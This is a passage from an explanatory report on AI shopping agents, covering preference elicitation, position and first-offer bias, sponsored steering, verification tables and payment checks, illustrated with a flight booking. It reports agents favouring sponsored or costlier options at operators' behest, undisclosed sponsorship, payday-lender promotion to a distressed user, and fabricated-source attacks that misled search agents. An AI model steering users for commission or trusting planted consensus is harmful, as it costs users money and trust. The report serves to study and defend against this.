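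An agent can raise a feature fairly by mentioning it along with its price, for the few options the user is seriously considering. If the $200 flight home excludes a checked bag and the $300 one includes it, the agent should tell Maya. She may only then remember that she is bringing back a suitcase of wine, which questions about time and price would not have revealed.

### Risk questionnaires as a test at scale

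Financial firms have asked people about their preferences for decades, usually through questionnaires about risk. In 2015 research commissioned by the OSC Investor Advisory Panel, an independent committee of Ontario's securities regulator, the company PlanPlus judged 83.3% of the questionnaires in use unfit for purpose. They had too few questions, confusing wording or arbitrary scoring, and 55% had no way to identify clients so averse to risk that they should hold only cash. Only 11% of firms could confirm that anyone had validated their questionnaire. Firms may have improved their questionnaires since then.

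Even the order of the answer options can affect the result. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a robo-adviser, a service that recommends investments automatically. Reversing the order changed the risk assessments and lowered the share of clients who invested by about 2.5 percentage points. In a separate survey of more than 3,000 experienced American investors, the order also affected stated preferences and expectations, so experience with investing is evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

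A good questionnaire is of little use if the adviser doesn't act on the answers. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined this with records from four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The records included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge. The researchers measured how much of the variation in clients' "risky share", the proportion of a portfolio held in equities, they could explain with different information:

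| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Client attributes | 12% |
| Which adviser the client had | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The last figure is less than the sum of the other two because they overlap, as some advisers have more clients of a particular type. Knowing the adviser adds 18 percentage points to what the client's attributes explain. That increase is one and a half times what the attributes explain by themselves.

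Advisers took their clients' answers into account. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But the choice of adviser could also make a large difference. The risky share differed by 20 percentage points between an adviser a quarter of the way up the range and one three-quarters of the way up.

To test whether advisers shape their clients' portfolios or clients just choose advisers who think like them, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. An adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted their clients' portfolios.

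The study can't show which portfolio would have been right for each client, and the two kinds of information together leave 70% of the variation unexplained. Poor questions probably account for part of the low 12%, since noisy answers predict little. Still, the forced switches show that a client with the same history could receive a different portfolio just because someone else chose it.

An AI model's own defaults may influence its choice, as an adviser can. An agent can test for this by changing one of the user's answers and choosing again. If Maya's answer changes from "time first" to "price first" and the agent still picks the $300 flight, it probably isn't using her answer.

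### Checking the answers before relying on them

Asking once is enough for a lunch order, but for a costly purchase or a preference it will use again, the agent should take four steps to check what it has learned.

**Restate the requirements.** The agent shows the user its written record of what they want and asks for corrections. For the return flight, it might write, "You need to be home by Monday night. You'd rather pay more for a shorter trip, up to about $20 for each hour saved. Is that right?" This catches obvious misunderstandings, but people also approve summaries that are slightly wrong, so the agent needs a second test.

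An agent can check its view of a user's preferences by predicting their choice between two options they haven't seen. It records its prediction before showing them the pair. If it is 89% sure that Maya puts time first, it should expect her to choose the more expensive flight 72% of the time, because even people who put time first sometimes pick the cheaper one. Its confidence rises to 98% if she chooses the more expensive flight and falls to 64% if she doesn't, so after one wrong prediction the agent should ask more questions rather than reverse its conclusion.

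When two answers conflict, the agent should show the user both and ask why they differ. Maya may have misread a departure time, or she may have noticed that the 7-hour flight left at dawn. In the second case, averaging her answers would lead the agent to treat her as someone who cares moderately about speed, when she cares about sleep. The agent also shouldn't assume that the later answer is better, because people rarely change their minds about travel within two minutes.

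**The agent should ask again when circumstances change.** If Maya's grandmother decides to fly home with her, the agent needs to ask again about stops and early departures, but not about the date. A change in the options can matter just as much. Suppose the shorter flight goes up to $450 before Maya books. It now costs $250 more than the other flight, or $50 for each of the five hours it saves. Her earlier choice only showed that she would pay $20 an hour, so the agent can't use it to justify the new fare.

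## Comparing options without relying on their rank

An agent can know exactly what Maya wants and still book the wrong flight because a website listed it first. This is position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in a list or on a page. Researchers measure it by moving a product to different positions and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

### The same product in different places

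*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop that shows eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent looks at a screenshot and puts one product in the basket. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and fitness watches, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. This randomisation let them separate the effect of a product's place on the page from the effect of its quality.

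They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j gets a score:

U_j = position + labels + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ (rating) + b₃ ln(number of reviews) + product's own appeal + chance

The probability that the agent picks product j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products, leaving out the chance term. If the eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these probabilities instead:

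| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th column | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st column | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd column | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd column | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, 4th column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

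All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences varied. A developer therefore can't correct the bias with a simple rule such as "trust the first item less", because that would help GPT-4.1 but make Claude worse.

The same estimates show how much extra a user might pay because of position. For Claude, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and each unit of ln(price) subtracted 1.623. The ratio of these numbers is 0.754, and e^0.754 is about 2.1, so a product in the top row could cost about 2.1 times as much as an identical one in the bottom row and still be equally likely to be chosen. The figure for GPT-4.1 is similar, but for Gemini, the price could be only 17% higher.

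Labels also had large effects. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, adding an "Overall Pick" label raised that to 24.3% for Claude, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini. The researchers assigned the label at random, so it contained no information about quality in this shop, though it may contain some in others.

Position and labels influence agents most when the user has said little. The researchers told the agents to choose something good for "a typical person" with no particular requirements. When they instead asked for a certain budget, colour or brand and only one product qualified, the newest models made almost no mistakes. Asking the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, although some position bias remained. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

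Removing the page layout didn't eliminate the position bias either. When the agents received the products as a plain text list with no images, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini favoured the third. An agent that gets flight options from an airline's data feed could therefore have the same bias as one that reads a website.

Agents sometimes missed small advantages. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated just 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Agents made fewer of these errors as the differences grew.

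These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a small update can change which position a model favors. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias moved from the bottom row to the top. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster on the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that position effects differ between models, and that "Sponsored" labels reduce selection while platform promotion increases it. A developer who corrects for an agent's measured bias would have to measure it again after every update.

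### Opening a listing and choosing it

In the mock shop, the agent sees everything it needs on one page. On most real sites it has to open a listing to read the details, so an option can lose out at two stages:

P(chosen) = P(opened) × P(chosen once opened)

Suppose an agent opens the tenth flight on a page 30% of the time and books it in 80% of those cases, or 24% of the time overall. Even a perfect final comparison could raise that to only 30%, because the agent never reads the flight's details in the other 70% of cases.

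Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separated the two stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with records of human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. They were less likely to open listings further down the page, though rank affected them less than it affected people. They were also least likely to open listings in the middle, a bias the human shoppers didn't have. Language models similarly tend to overlook what is in the middle of long documents.

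At the second stage, position affected the choice mainly when the models were set to use less reasoning effort. More effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by paying for more computation, which is easier to justify for expensive purchases such as flights.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models. The researchers' software edits each web page before the agent reads it, so they can change a price or add a sales message without building a shop. Product order, price, ratings and persuasive messages all strongly influenced what the agents chose, and had far less influence on people. The messages included appeals to authority, claims of popularity and warnings that stock was running out,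 and they worked even when the products were otherwise identical.

The two studies compared different things, so both results can be true even though they seem to conflict on whether agents are more easily swayed than people. Wadi and Ma compared agents with people on which listings they open, and an agent can open many with little effort. Cherep and colleagues measured which product the agents finally chose. An agent could well read more listings than a person would and then be more swayed by a "bestseller" message in one of them.

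Cherep and colleagues also found that agents treated a user's preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. That protects the user from a persuasive listing but can exclude a good option. If Maya says she'd like to keep the fare low, an agent might reject a much better flight because it costs $10 more.

### Taking the first offer

When agents negotiate with sellers, the order in which offers arrive can matter as much as their position on a page. First-proposal bias is a tendency to accept the first offer without waiting for better ones.

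*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent looking for a Mexican restaurant with free parking, for example, could search, message the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. All the models tested were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

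The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only with ideal search conditions, and performance fell sharply as the scale increased. This is surprising, since more choice should help an agent that compares options well. Suppose offers are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to the user, with every value equally likely. The best of n offers is then worth 100 × n/(n + 1) dollars on average:

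| Offers compared | Average value of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50 |
| 3 | $75 |
| 10 | $91 |
| 30 | $97 |
| 100 | $99 |

An agent that takes the first offer gets $50, no matter how many businesses would have replied. Waiting for two more offers adds $25, while going from 30 offers to 100 adds only about $2. The agent could lose that $2 by reading the longer list even slightly less carefully.

The agent should count only options that meet the requirements. If one flight in ten lands in time for Maya's dinner, the agent has to look at about 30 flights to find three worth comparing.

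An agent can reduce first-proposal bias by setting a deadline before any offers arrive and comparing them all when it passes. It can make an exception if a suitable offer is about to expire, but a seller can invent an expiry time to hurry the agent. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025 with synthetic businesses and customers, so the size of the bias may be different in a real market today.

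### Recommendations that somebody has paid for

In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a "Sponsored" label lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% for Claude and about 8% for the other two models. But sellers mainly pay for a better position. If a product with a 10% chance of being selected by Claude gets the label and also moves from the bottom row to the top, the estimates imply that its chance rises to about 25%.

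Agents are much less likely to avoid sponsored options when the company running the agent has the sponsorship deal. In a 2026 study, Wu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant and told them that some airlines sponsored the site. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The assistant saw two flights to Mumbai with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time.

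In a second test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline. The open models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of cases on average, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. An agent that treats the user's choice as settled would have no reason to mention the sponsored flight.

Maier and colleagues then added about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence, to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table first. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. This probably works because the model starts with a different task. After listing similar flights at $1,350 and $600, it can give few reasons to recommend the more expensive one.

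Errors can easily distort the exact rates in this kind of experiment. In an early run, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because the model grading the answers had used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Such an error is unlikely to explain the drop to 1.0%, since the same model graded the answers with and without the table. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to closer choices. A fare twice as high is easy to spot in a table, but a commission might still determine the choice between flights that differ by $20.

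Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, measured this kind of steering. A model playing an online travel agency was told that it earned commission and wrote messages about holiday packages. Another model, playing the traveller, read either that message or a plain factual description of the same package, and a fixed rule turned its impressions into a decision. With one model as the traveller, the sales message produced a net 11 extra acceptances in 143 comparisons, or 7.69 percentage points. With another it produced 5, too few to rule out chance, though a larger run of 270 also found an effect. Liu chose cases where the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary bookings would be smaller.

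People are also easy to steer. Liu reports two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which a total of 2,012 participants chose e-books. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants using a traditional search page chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time, about what chance would produce. Those using a language model chose them 61.2% of the time, and most didn't notice the steering.

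On a search page, a user can see the "Sponsored" tag and skip to the next result. Liu points out that when an assistant reduces ten hotels to one sentence, there is no place for the tag. A general notice that the company earns commission is a poor substitute, because the user can't tell whether the commission influenced this recommendation.

### A procedure for comparing options

An agent can counter most of these effects by controlling the order in which it works:

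1. **Remove options that fail a requirement, before looking at rank.** An unsuitable option can't win on presentation if the agent has already discarded it. The agent should compare numbers and dates with a program where it can, since an overall impression leaves room for a persuasive label.
2. **Widen the candidate set.** The agent should change the sorting, look beyond the first page and try a second seller, then filter the new options in the same way. It should also include doing nothing, if the user could reasonably choose that.
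3. **Put the same attributes side by side.** Sellers describe their products by their strengths, so one listing may stress the price and another the free bag. A shared set of columns makes the options comparable and exposes missing facts. The attributes should come from the user's requirements and preferences, and the agent should leave out badges and slogans.
4. **Shuffle the order and choose again.** If the choice changes, something other than the user's needs is affecting it.
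5. **Disclose commercial interests.** The agent should say whether anyone paid for an option's placement, whether its own operator earns more from it, and which sellers it couldn't search. This belongs next to the option concerned, where the user can take it into account.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first step. In its shopping tasks, one product met every condition in the request and each alternative missed exactly one. The researchers made an inferior product look more attractive, for instance by attributing it to a famous brand, announcing a flash sale or claiming it had sold more than 10,000 units in a month. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, often chose the inferior product even though they could work out which product was best.

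A strict filter would have removed the inferior product regardless of its label. However, the product failed to meet a secondary condition, such as a preferred brand, which a real user might have been willing to give up. An agent that also filters on preferences may throw out options the user would have liked. It should keep those options in the table and mark what each one lacks.

The second step matters most when every option is bad. Maier and colleagues instructed assistants to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and then described a user in financial distress. The open models promoted a lender in 95.8% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. A neutral table of three payday lenders could help the user find the cheapest one, but the user may need debt advice instead of another loan.

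### The procedure applied to Maya's flight

Suppose Maya tells the agent that she has to be at the dinner on Friday at 20:00, that she needs to land by 18:30 to get there, and that she has a suitcase to check in. The website lists four flights in this order:

| Place | Flight | Fare shown | Lands | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $420 | Saturday 11:00 | Cheapest |
| 2 | C | $610 | Friday 14:00 | Sponsored |
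| 3 | D | $450 | Friday 19:30 | Popular |
| 4 | B | $520 | Friday 17:00 | None |

The agent removes A and D because they land too late. If it had ranked first and filtered afterwards, it might have spent its effort on A, or talked itself into D because half an hour seems almost enough. Only C and B remain, so it searches the airlines' own sites and finds Flight E for $470. It then fills in the same attributes for all three:

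| | Flight B | Flight C | Flight E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare with one checked bag | $520 | $610 | $500 |
| Lands on Friday | 17:00 | 14:00 | 16:00 |
| Stops | None | None | One |
| Refund if she cancels | Unknown | Full | None |
| Paid placement | No | Yes | No |

Flight E looked $50 cheaper than Flight B, but its fare didn't include a bag, which costs $30, so it is really $20 cheaper. The table also lacks Flight B's refund terms because they weren't in the listing, so the agent has to look them up before it can say how B compares with the other two.

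Flight C stays in the table even though it is sponsored. It is the most expensive flight, but it is the only one Maya can definitely cancel. An agent that rejected every sponsored option would again be judging flights by their labels, and a user worried about having to cancel would miss the best option.

### What the shuffle test can reveal

The agent now chooses among the three flights several times, changing the order so that each flight appears once in each place. Three orders are enough for this. It should make each choice from scratch, because a model that can see its previous answer may simply repeat it. Here are three possible sets of results:

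| Order shown | Steady choice | Choice follows position | Choice changes between two flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, E | B | B | B |
| C, E, B | B | C | B |
| E, B, C | B | E | E |

If the agent picks Flight B every time, the flight's position in the list isn't determining the choice. An agent choosing at random would give the same answer all three times in only one case out of nine.

If the agent always picks whichever flight is listed first, it has no reason besides the order to prefer any of them. It should go back to the table and state which differences matter to Maya, rather than pick one of the three anyway or justify its last answer. If her preferences don't favour any flight, it should ask her.

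If the choice switches between flights B and E, the two may be nearly equal for Maya. Flight E is $20 cheaper and lands an hour earlier, but it has a stop. The agent can book either if she doesn't mind which she takes, but if she hates changing planes or will be travelling with her grandmother, the agent should find that out before paying.

A model may answer differently when it sees the same list twice, so some changes aren't caused by order. The agent can check for this by also running one of the orders twice. If it picks a different flight from an identical list, it can't assume that position caused every switch it made when the order changed.

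When two options are close in quality, their order can often change which one a model picks. @LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swapped the order and asked again. The median model changed its decision in 45% of the pairs that gave a decisive result, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Two versions of one story may be closer in quality than most flights, so swapping the order would probably change an agent's choice less often when booking for Maya.

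An agent can choose the same option every time the list is shuffled and still be wrong. A "bestseller" badge moves with the product, so it has the same influence in every order. So does an instruction to favour a sponsor, a false statement in a listing or a requirement that the agent recorded incorrectly. Shuffling also can't add an option that the agent never found. It tests for one source of error and takes little compute, but each repeat requires another run of the model, so an agent can skip it when ordering lunch and use it when booking a non-refundable flight.

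### Getting around the provider's own list

An agent can also try to use a seller's recommender for the user's benefit. Sato's AgentRecommender, described earlier, does this by applying the user's conditions to a shop's lists and following the shop's recommendations to other product pages.

This approach doesn't need the shop's cooperation or access to its scoring formula, and the agent can apply the same conditions at several shops. However, the shop's recommender still determines which products each page links to. If it never recommends a cheap own-brand item, the agent could follow many links without finding it. Searching for the product directly or checking a competitor may add more options than following links.

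Sato tested the method on a mix of prices, which a program can check exactly. A requirement like "good for a family with a toddler" is much harder to impose on a list, because the agent has to judge each product before it can tell whether the list is improving. A shop could also block agents that open many pages, just as United blocks unauthorised bookings.

### Training an agent to be loyal to its user

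Another remedy is to train the model to put the user's interests first, so that the user doesn't have to know about comparison tables. Maier and colleagues think this is needed in cases like the payday loans, where they don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the problem.

Current training partly works against comparing options without relying on their rank, because models learn to put the instructions of the company that runs them above the user's. Companies need this to keep a support assistant on topic or stop users from getting free products, but it also means that a model may follow an instruction to favour a sponsor.

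A loyal agent would have to tell these instructions apart. It could agree to sell only partner airlines' flights, as long as it tells Maya about the restriction. It should refuse to hide a cheaper flight it has already found, or to describe a sponsored flight as the best for her when it isn't. Some instructions are harder to judge, such as one to mention a partner's flights first, which could sway her choice through position bias.

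A developer can test whether an agent is loyal to the user by changing only which option earns a commission. If the agent recommends Flight C when its operator earns a commission on C, and Flight B when the commission moves to B, it is choosing for the commission rather than for Maya. As with shuffling, a recommendation that stays the same isn't proof of a good choice.

Training an agent to be loyal to the user wouldn't remove position bias, because an agent can favor the top row without a conflict of interest. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop showed this bias although they were told to help the shopper and had no seller to serve. Even a completely loyal agent needs to filter, compare and shuffle the options before it chooses.

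## Checking the chosen option and deciding whether to act

Before a step that is hard to undo, such as paying, signing a contract or giving a stranger an address, an agent should check the chosen option against the user's requirements one last time. Even a careful comparison of flights only establishes that one is better than the others the agent found. That flight may still be wrong for the user, and some of the facts may have changed by the time the agent reaches the payment page.

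### Marking each requirement met, failed or unknown

The agent gives each requirement one of three marks and notes where the evidence came from and when. Say Maya has added that she won't pay more than $550. The check for Flight B might look like this:

| Requirement | What the agent found | Source and time | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands in Lisbon by 18:30 on Friday | Due at 17:00 | Airline's site, today 10:40 | Met |
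| Costs at most $550 with a checked bag | $520 with the bag | Airline's payment page, today 10:42 | Met |
| Maya is free when it leaves | Leaves early on Friday; her calendar is blank | Calendar, today 10:41 | Unknown |
| The name on the ticket matches her passport | A saved profile from 2024 | Profile; no passport on file | Unknown |
| Maya accepts the refund terms | The listing doesn't give them | None | Unknown |

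If any requirement fails, the option fails. If none fails but one or more are unknown, the option's result is unknown. The option passes only if every requirement is met. The logician Stephen Kleene defined "and" the same way in his three-valued logic.

A programmer can easily mistakenly write a program that stops only when a requirement fails. That program would book Flight B, because no requirement in the table has failed. The program has to confirm that every requirement is marked "met", so that it never treats an unknown as met.

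The agent can look up the refund terms itself. It can then send Maya one message that states them and asks whether she can leave early on Friday and how her name appears in her passport.

The times matter because some facts go out of date faster than others. The name on Maya's passport will be the same this afternoon, but a fare can change within minutes, so the agent should read the price and schedule again just before it pays. If Flight B now costs $560, it fails the price requirement, regardless of the price recorded at 10:42.

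A check covers only the requirements that the agent thought to list. Ning and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice they had a decision to make, and a table built from the same agent's notes would have the same gap. A developer can reduce this risk by starting every check with fixed rows for the total cost, the date and time, what the user can't undo, and what personal information the action will reveal.

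### How small errors add up

"Met" means that the agent has good evidence, and good evidence is sometimes wrong. If an option depends on five facts, each 95% likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The table gives the result for other numbers of facts:

| Number of facts | Each 90% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
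|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Errors often have a common cause. An agent that opened the page for the wrong Friday may get the fare, the landing time and the seat all wrong. At a given error rate, errors that occur together affect fewer bookings, so all the facts in a booking are more likely to be correct. If each of five facts is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is between 75%, if no two errors ever occur in the same booking, and 95%, if the errors always occur together.

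An agent with limited time should focus on verifying its least reliable fact. If four facts are each 99% reliable and one is 70% reliable, the chance that all five are correct is 67%. Raising the least reliable fact to 95% increases that chance to 91%, while making the other four certain would increase it only to 70%.

### Facts that need a second source

A second source helps only if it could be right when the first is wrong. Suppose the agent considers a claim equally likely to be true or false. If a source that is 95% reliable confirms the claim, the odds that it is true become 19 to 1. If an independent source with the same reliability also confirms it, the odds rise to 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 95%.

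A seller's product page, advertisements and marketplace listing all come from the seller, so matching claims across them count as only one claim. The seller also benefits if the agent believes them. The seller is still the best source on terms it sets, such as its price, baggage allowance and refund policy, but it has no such authority over whether a hotel is quiet, a cream suits sensitive skin or a flight usually arrives on time.

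An agent should look for a second source when a mistake would make the option fail, the user could not easily undo the mistake, and the only evidence comes from an interested party or an old memory. The airline's site is enough to show that Flight B is scheduled to land at 17:00. But a delay of more than 90 minutes would take Maya past her latest safe landing time, so the agent should also check the flight's punctuality record using a source other than the airline.

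Fabricated sources can mislead a model that judges an option by how many sources support it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In one version, they replaced the top three search results with invented pages, made to look like an institution's page, a news article and a forum post, that all supported the same product or service. On average, the models recommended it in 24.8% of cases. The rate rose to 37.2% when a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both.

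The invented consensus never misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it misled Gemini 3 Flash in 73% of cases. Across the experiment, adding distinct pages made the attack more successful, but repeating one page did not. The models evidently gave little weight to plain repetition but could mistake differently presented copies for independent evidence. Newer models may do better.

Agents can also be too suspicious. In a separate test of add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine framework for building agents, in eight of ten cases that contained no attack. An agent that rejected genuine airline sites this often would protect Maya's money but could fail to book her flight to Lisbon.

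### The threshold for acting

How sure the agent has to be depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. Let G be the gain if the option fits, L the loss if it doesn't, and p the probability that it fits. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

If acting on an option gains the user $100 when it fits and loses $20 when it doesn't, the agent should act only if the chance of fitting is above 20/120, or 17%. If the loss is $400, the threshold rises to 400/500, or 80%. An option that depends on five independent facts, each 95% likely to be true, has a 77% chance of fitting, so the agent should act in the first case but not in the second. On average, acting would gain the user about $73 in the first case and lose about $13 in the second.

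With a threshold of 17%, an agent could act on a 20% chance of being right. It would be wrong four times out of five, but the user would still come out $4 ahead on average. This holds only if the $20 covers everything a mistake costs the user, including the time it takes to return things. If that trouble is worth another $30, the loss is $50 and the threshold rises to 33%.

The formula also compares acting only with doing nothing. Asking a question or choosing a safer option may be better than both, even when p is above the threshold. The estimate of p may also be inaccurate, since models are poor at estimating their own reliability, so when p is only just above the threshold, the agent should find out more before acting.

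Clearing the threshold doesn't show that an unknown requirement is met. If the action is hard to undo, the agent should resolve the unknowns first and then apply the threshold to any remaining doubt. If the user can cancel for free, the agent can act while a requirement is still unknown, as long as it clears the threshold and tells the user what it didn't know.

The missing refund terms determine how much evidence the agent needs about everything else before it books Flight B. If the flight suits Maya, it is worth $200 to her after the fare, as before. If it doesn't suit her and the ticket is non-refundable, she loses $520, so the agent has to be at least 72% sure that it does. If she can cancel for $50, 20% is enough.

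### Act, ask, present the choice or decline

The check and the threshold lead to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the agent does for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Every requirement is met, p is above the threshold and the user has authorised the action | Books Flight B and sends her the details |
| Ask | The user can settle an unknown | Asks whether she can leave early on Friday |
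| Present the choice | Several options pass but differ on something only the user can weigh | Shows her Flight B and Flight E, which is $20 cheaper but has a stop |
| Decline and say why | No option passes, or the agent can't settle an unknown and the possible loss is too large | Tells her that every flight landing by 18:30 now costs more than $550 |

An agent should ask a question when it lacks information about the user, and present the choice when the user hasn't yet decided on a trade-off. An agent that confuses the two wastes the user's time. For example, if Maya can't leave on Friday morning, comparing two Friday flights doesn't help her.

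When the agent declines, it should say which requirement blocked the purchase and what would change the result. If it tells Maya that the cheapest flight that meets her other requirements costs $560, she can raise her limit by $10. She would have to start again if it said only, "I couldn't find a suitable flight."

Declining to buy can leave a user worse off than a poor purchase would. If the last seat is about to sell and Maya doesn't answer, an agent that waits may make her miss the dinner. She can prevent this by deciding beforehand what the agent should do if it can't reach her, such as whether it may spend up to $600.

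### A health agent that waits before it advises

Some agents already hold back a recommendation until they know enough about the person. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that Google researchers built to study health advice, using data from wearable devices and medical records. Its health coach has to find out the user's goal, their reason for having it and constraints such as time, money and family circumstances. It also asks what they have already tried.

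The researchers first put all of these instructions in one prompt. In pilot tests, agents built this way either gave advice before they had enough context or kept asking questions and never gave any. They therefore added a Recommendation Module, a separate component that decides when to advise. Before the coach moves on to advice, the module confirms with the user that the conversation has covered enough. A booking agent could do the same by asking Maya, just before it buys, whether anything else would rule a flight out.

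In one sample conversation, a user wants to know how much time to spend on social media each day. The coach first asks how much time they want to spend and how much they need for work and friends. It eventually recommends two hours, the figure the user had called realistic. That may be good coaching, but someone who wanted an expert opinion could find it exasperating.

In a test of the coach, 31 people discussed a health concern of their choice with it and with the same Gemini model given a short, general instruction to act as a coach. Conversations reached a natural end 83.9% of the time with the full coach and 74.2% with the simpler version. The others stopped because they had become unproductive. Three professional coaches then compared the transcripts. They preferred the full coach 64.5% to 72.0% of the time on the skills it was meant to have, such as clarifying the person's situation,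 but only 53.8% of the time on the quality of its recommendations.

So the coach handled the conversation better, but its advice was only slightly better, if at all. The two versions also differed in ways other than the Recommendation Module, so it is impossible to tell how much the module contributed.

A gate like this can become a nuisance if it makes the agent ask for things it could look up. Heydari and colleagues dealt with this in the complete system, where the coach works with two other agents. Before replying, the lead agent reviews its draft and removes questions it can answer from the user's data, such as how long they slept last week.

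### Where to put the check

A developer can put the check in the agent's prompt, in a separate model or in the code that sends the payment.

An instruction in the prompt takes little effort to add and can cover any requirement that someone can put into words. But the same model that is trying to finish the booking also decides whether the check has passed, and it can skip a step. Chen and colleagues found that adding instructions to examine sources and cross-check claims reduced the number of successful attacks but did not eliminate them.

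A separate model can reassess the option. It should see Maya's requirements and the airline's page, but not the agent's argument for Flight B, which might persuade it too. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that models judge their own mistakes poorly. When an attack had succeeded, models rated their own misled answers 0.312 higher on average than an outside judge did. A checker based on the same model may miss some of the same errors, even if it hasn't seen the agent's argument.

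Extra models also take time. The complete health agent, which did much more than check answers, averaged 205 seconds and 6.5 model calls per reply. A single agent took 36 seconds and three calls. Maya would probably accept a three-minute wait for a safer flight booking, but not for a sandwich order.

Code can make the check compulsory by blocking the payment function unless the table is complete, every mark is "met" and every source is recent enough. It can also do some of the checking, such as confirming that 17:00 is before 18:30 and that $520 is less than $550. But it can't determine whether a hotel is quiet, and if the model copied the landing time from the wrong page, the code will approve the wrong time.

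For an expensive purchase, it makes sense to use all three. The agent fills in the table, a separate model reviews the entries that require judgement, and code compares the numbers and controls the payment. The code has to cover every way the agent can commit the user to a purchase, or the agent may find one without a check.

### What a payment mandate proves

The payments industry is building a check of this kind into purchases. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. A working group led by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard system for recording what users approved,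 according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2 of AP2 added purchases made while the user is away. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the protocol still has a pre-release version number.

AP2 relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it authorises one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase works when the user is away:

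1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants to buy.
2. The user approves the limits on a trusted screen, for example with a fingerprint. This produces the open mandates.
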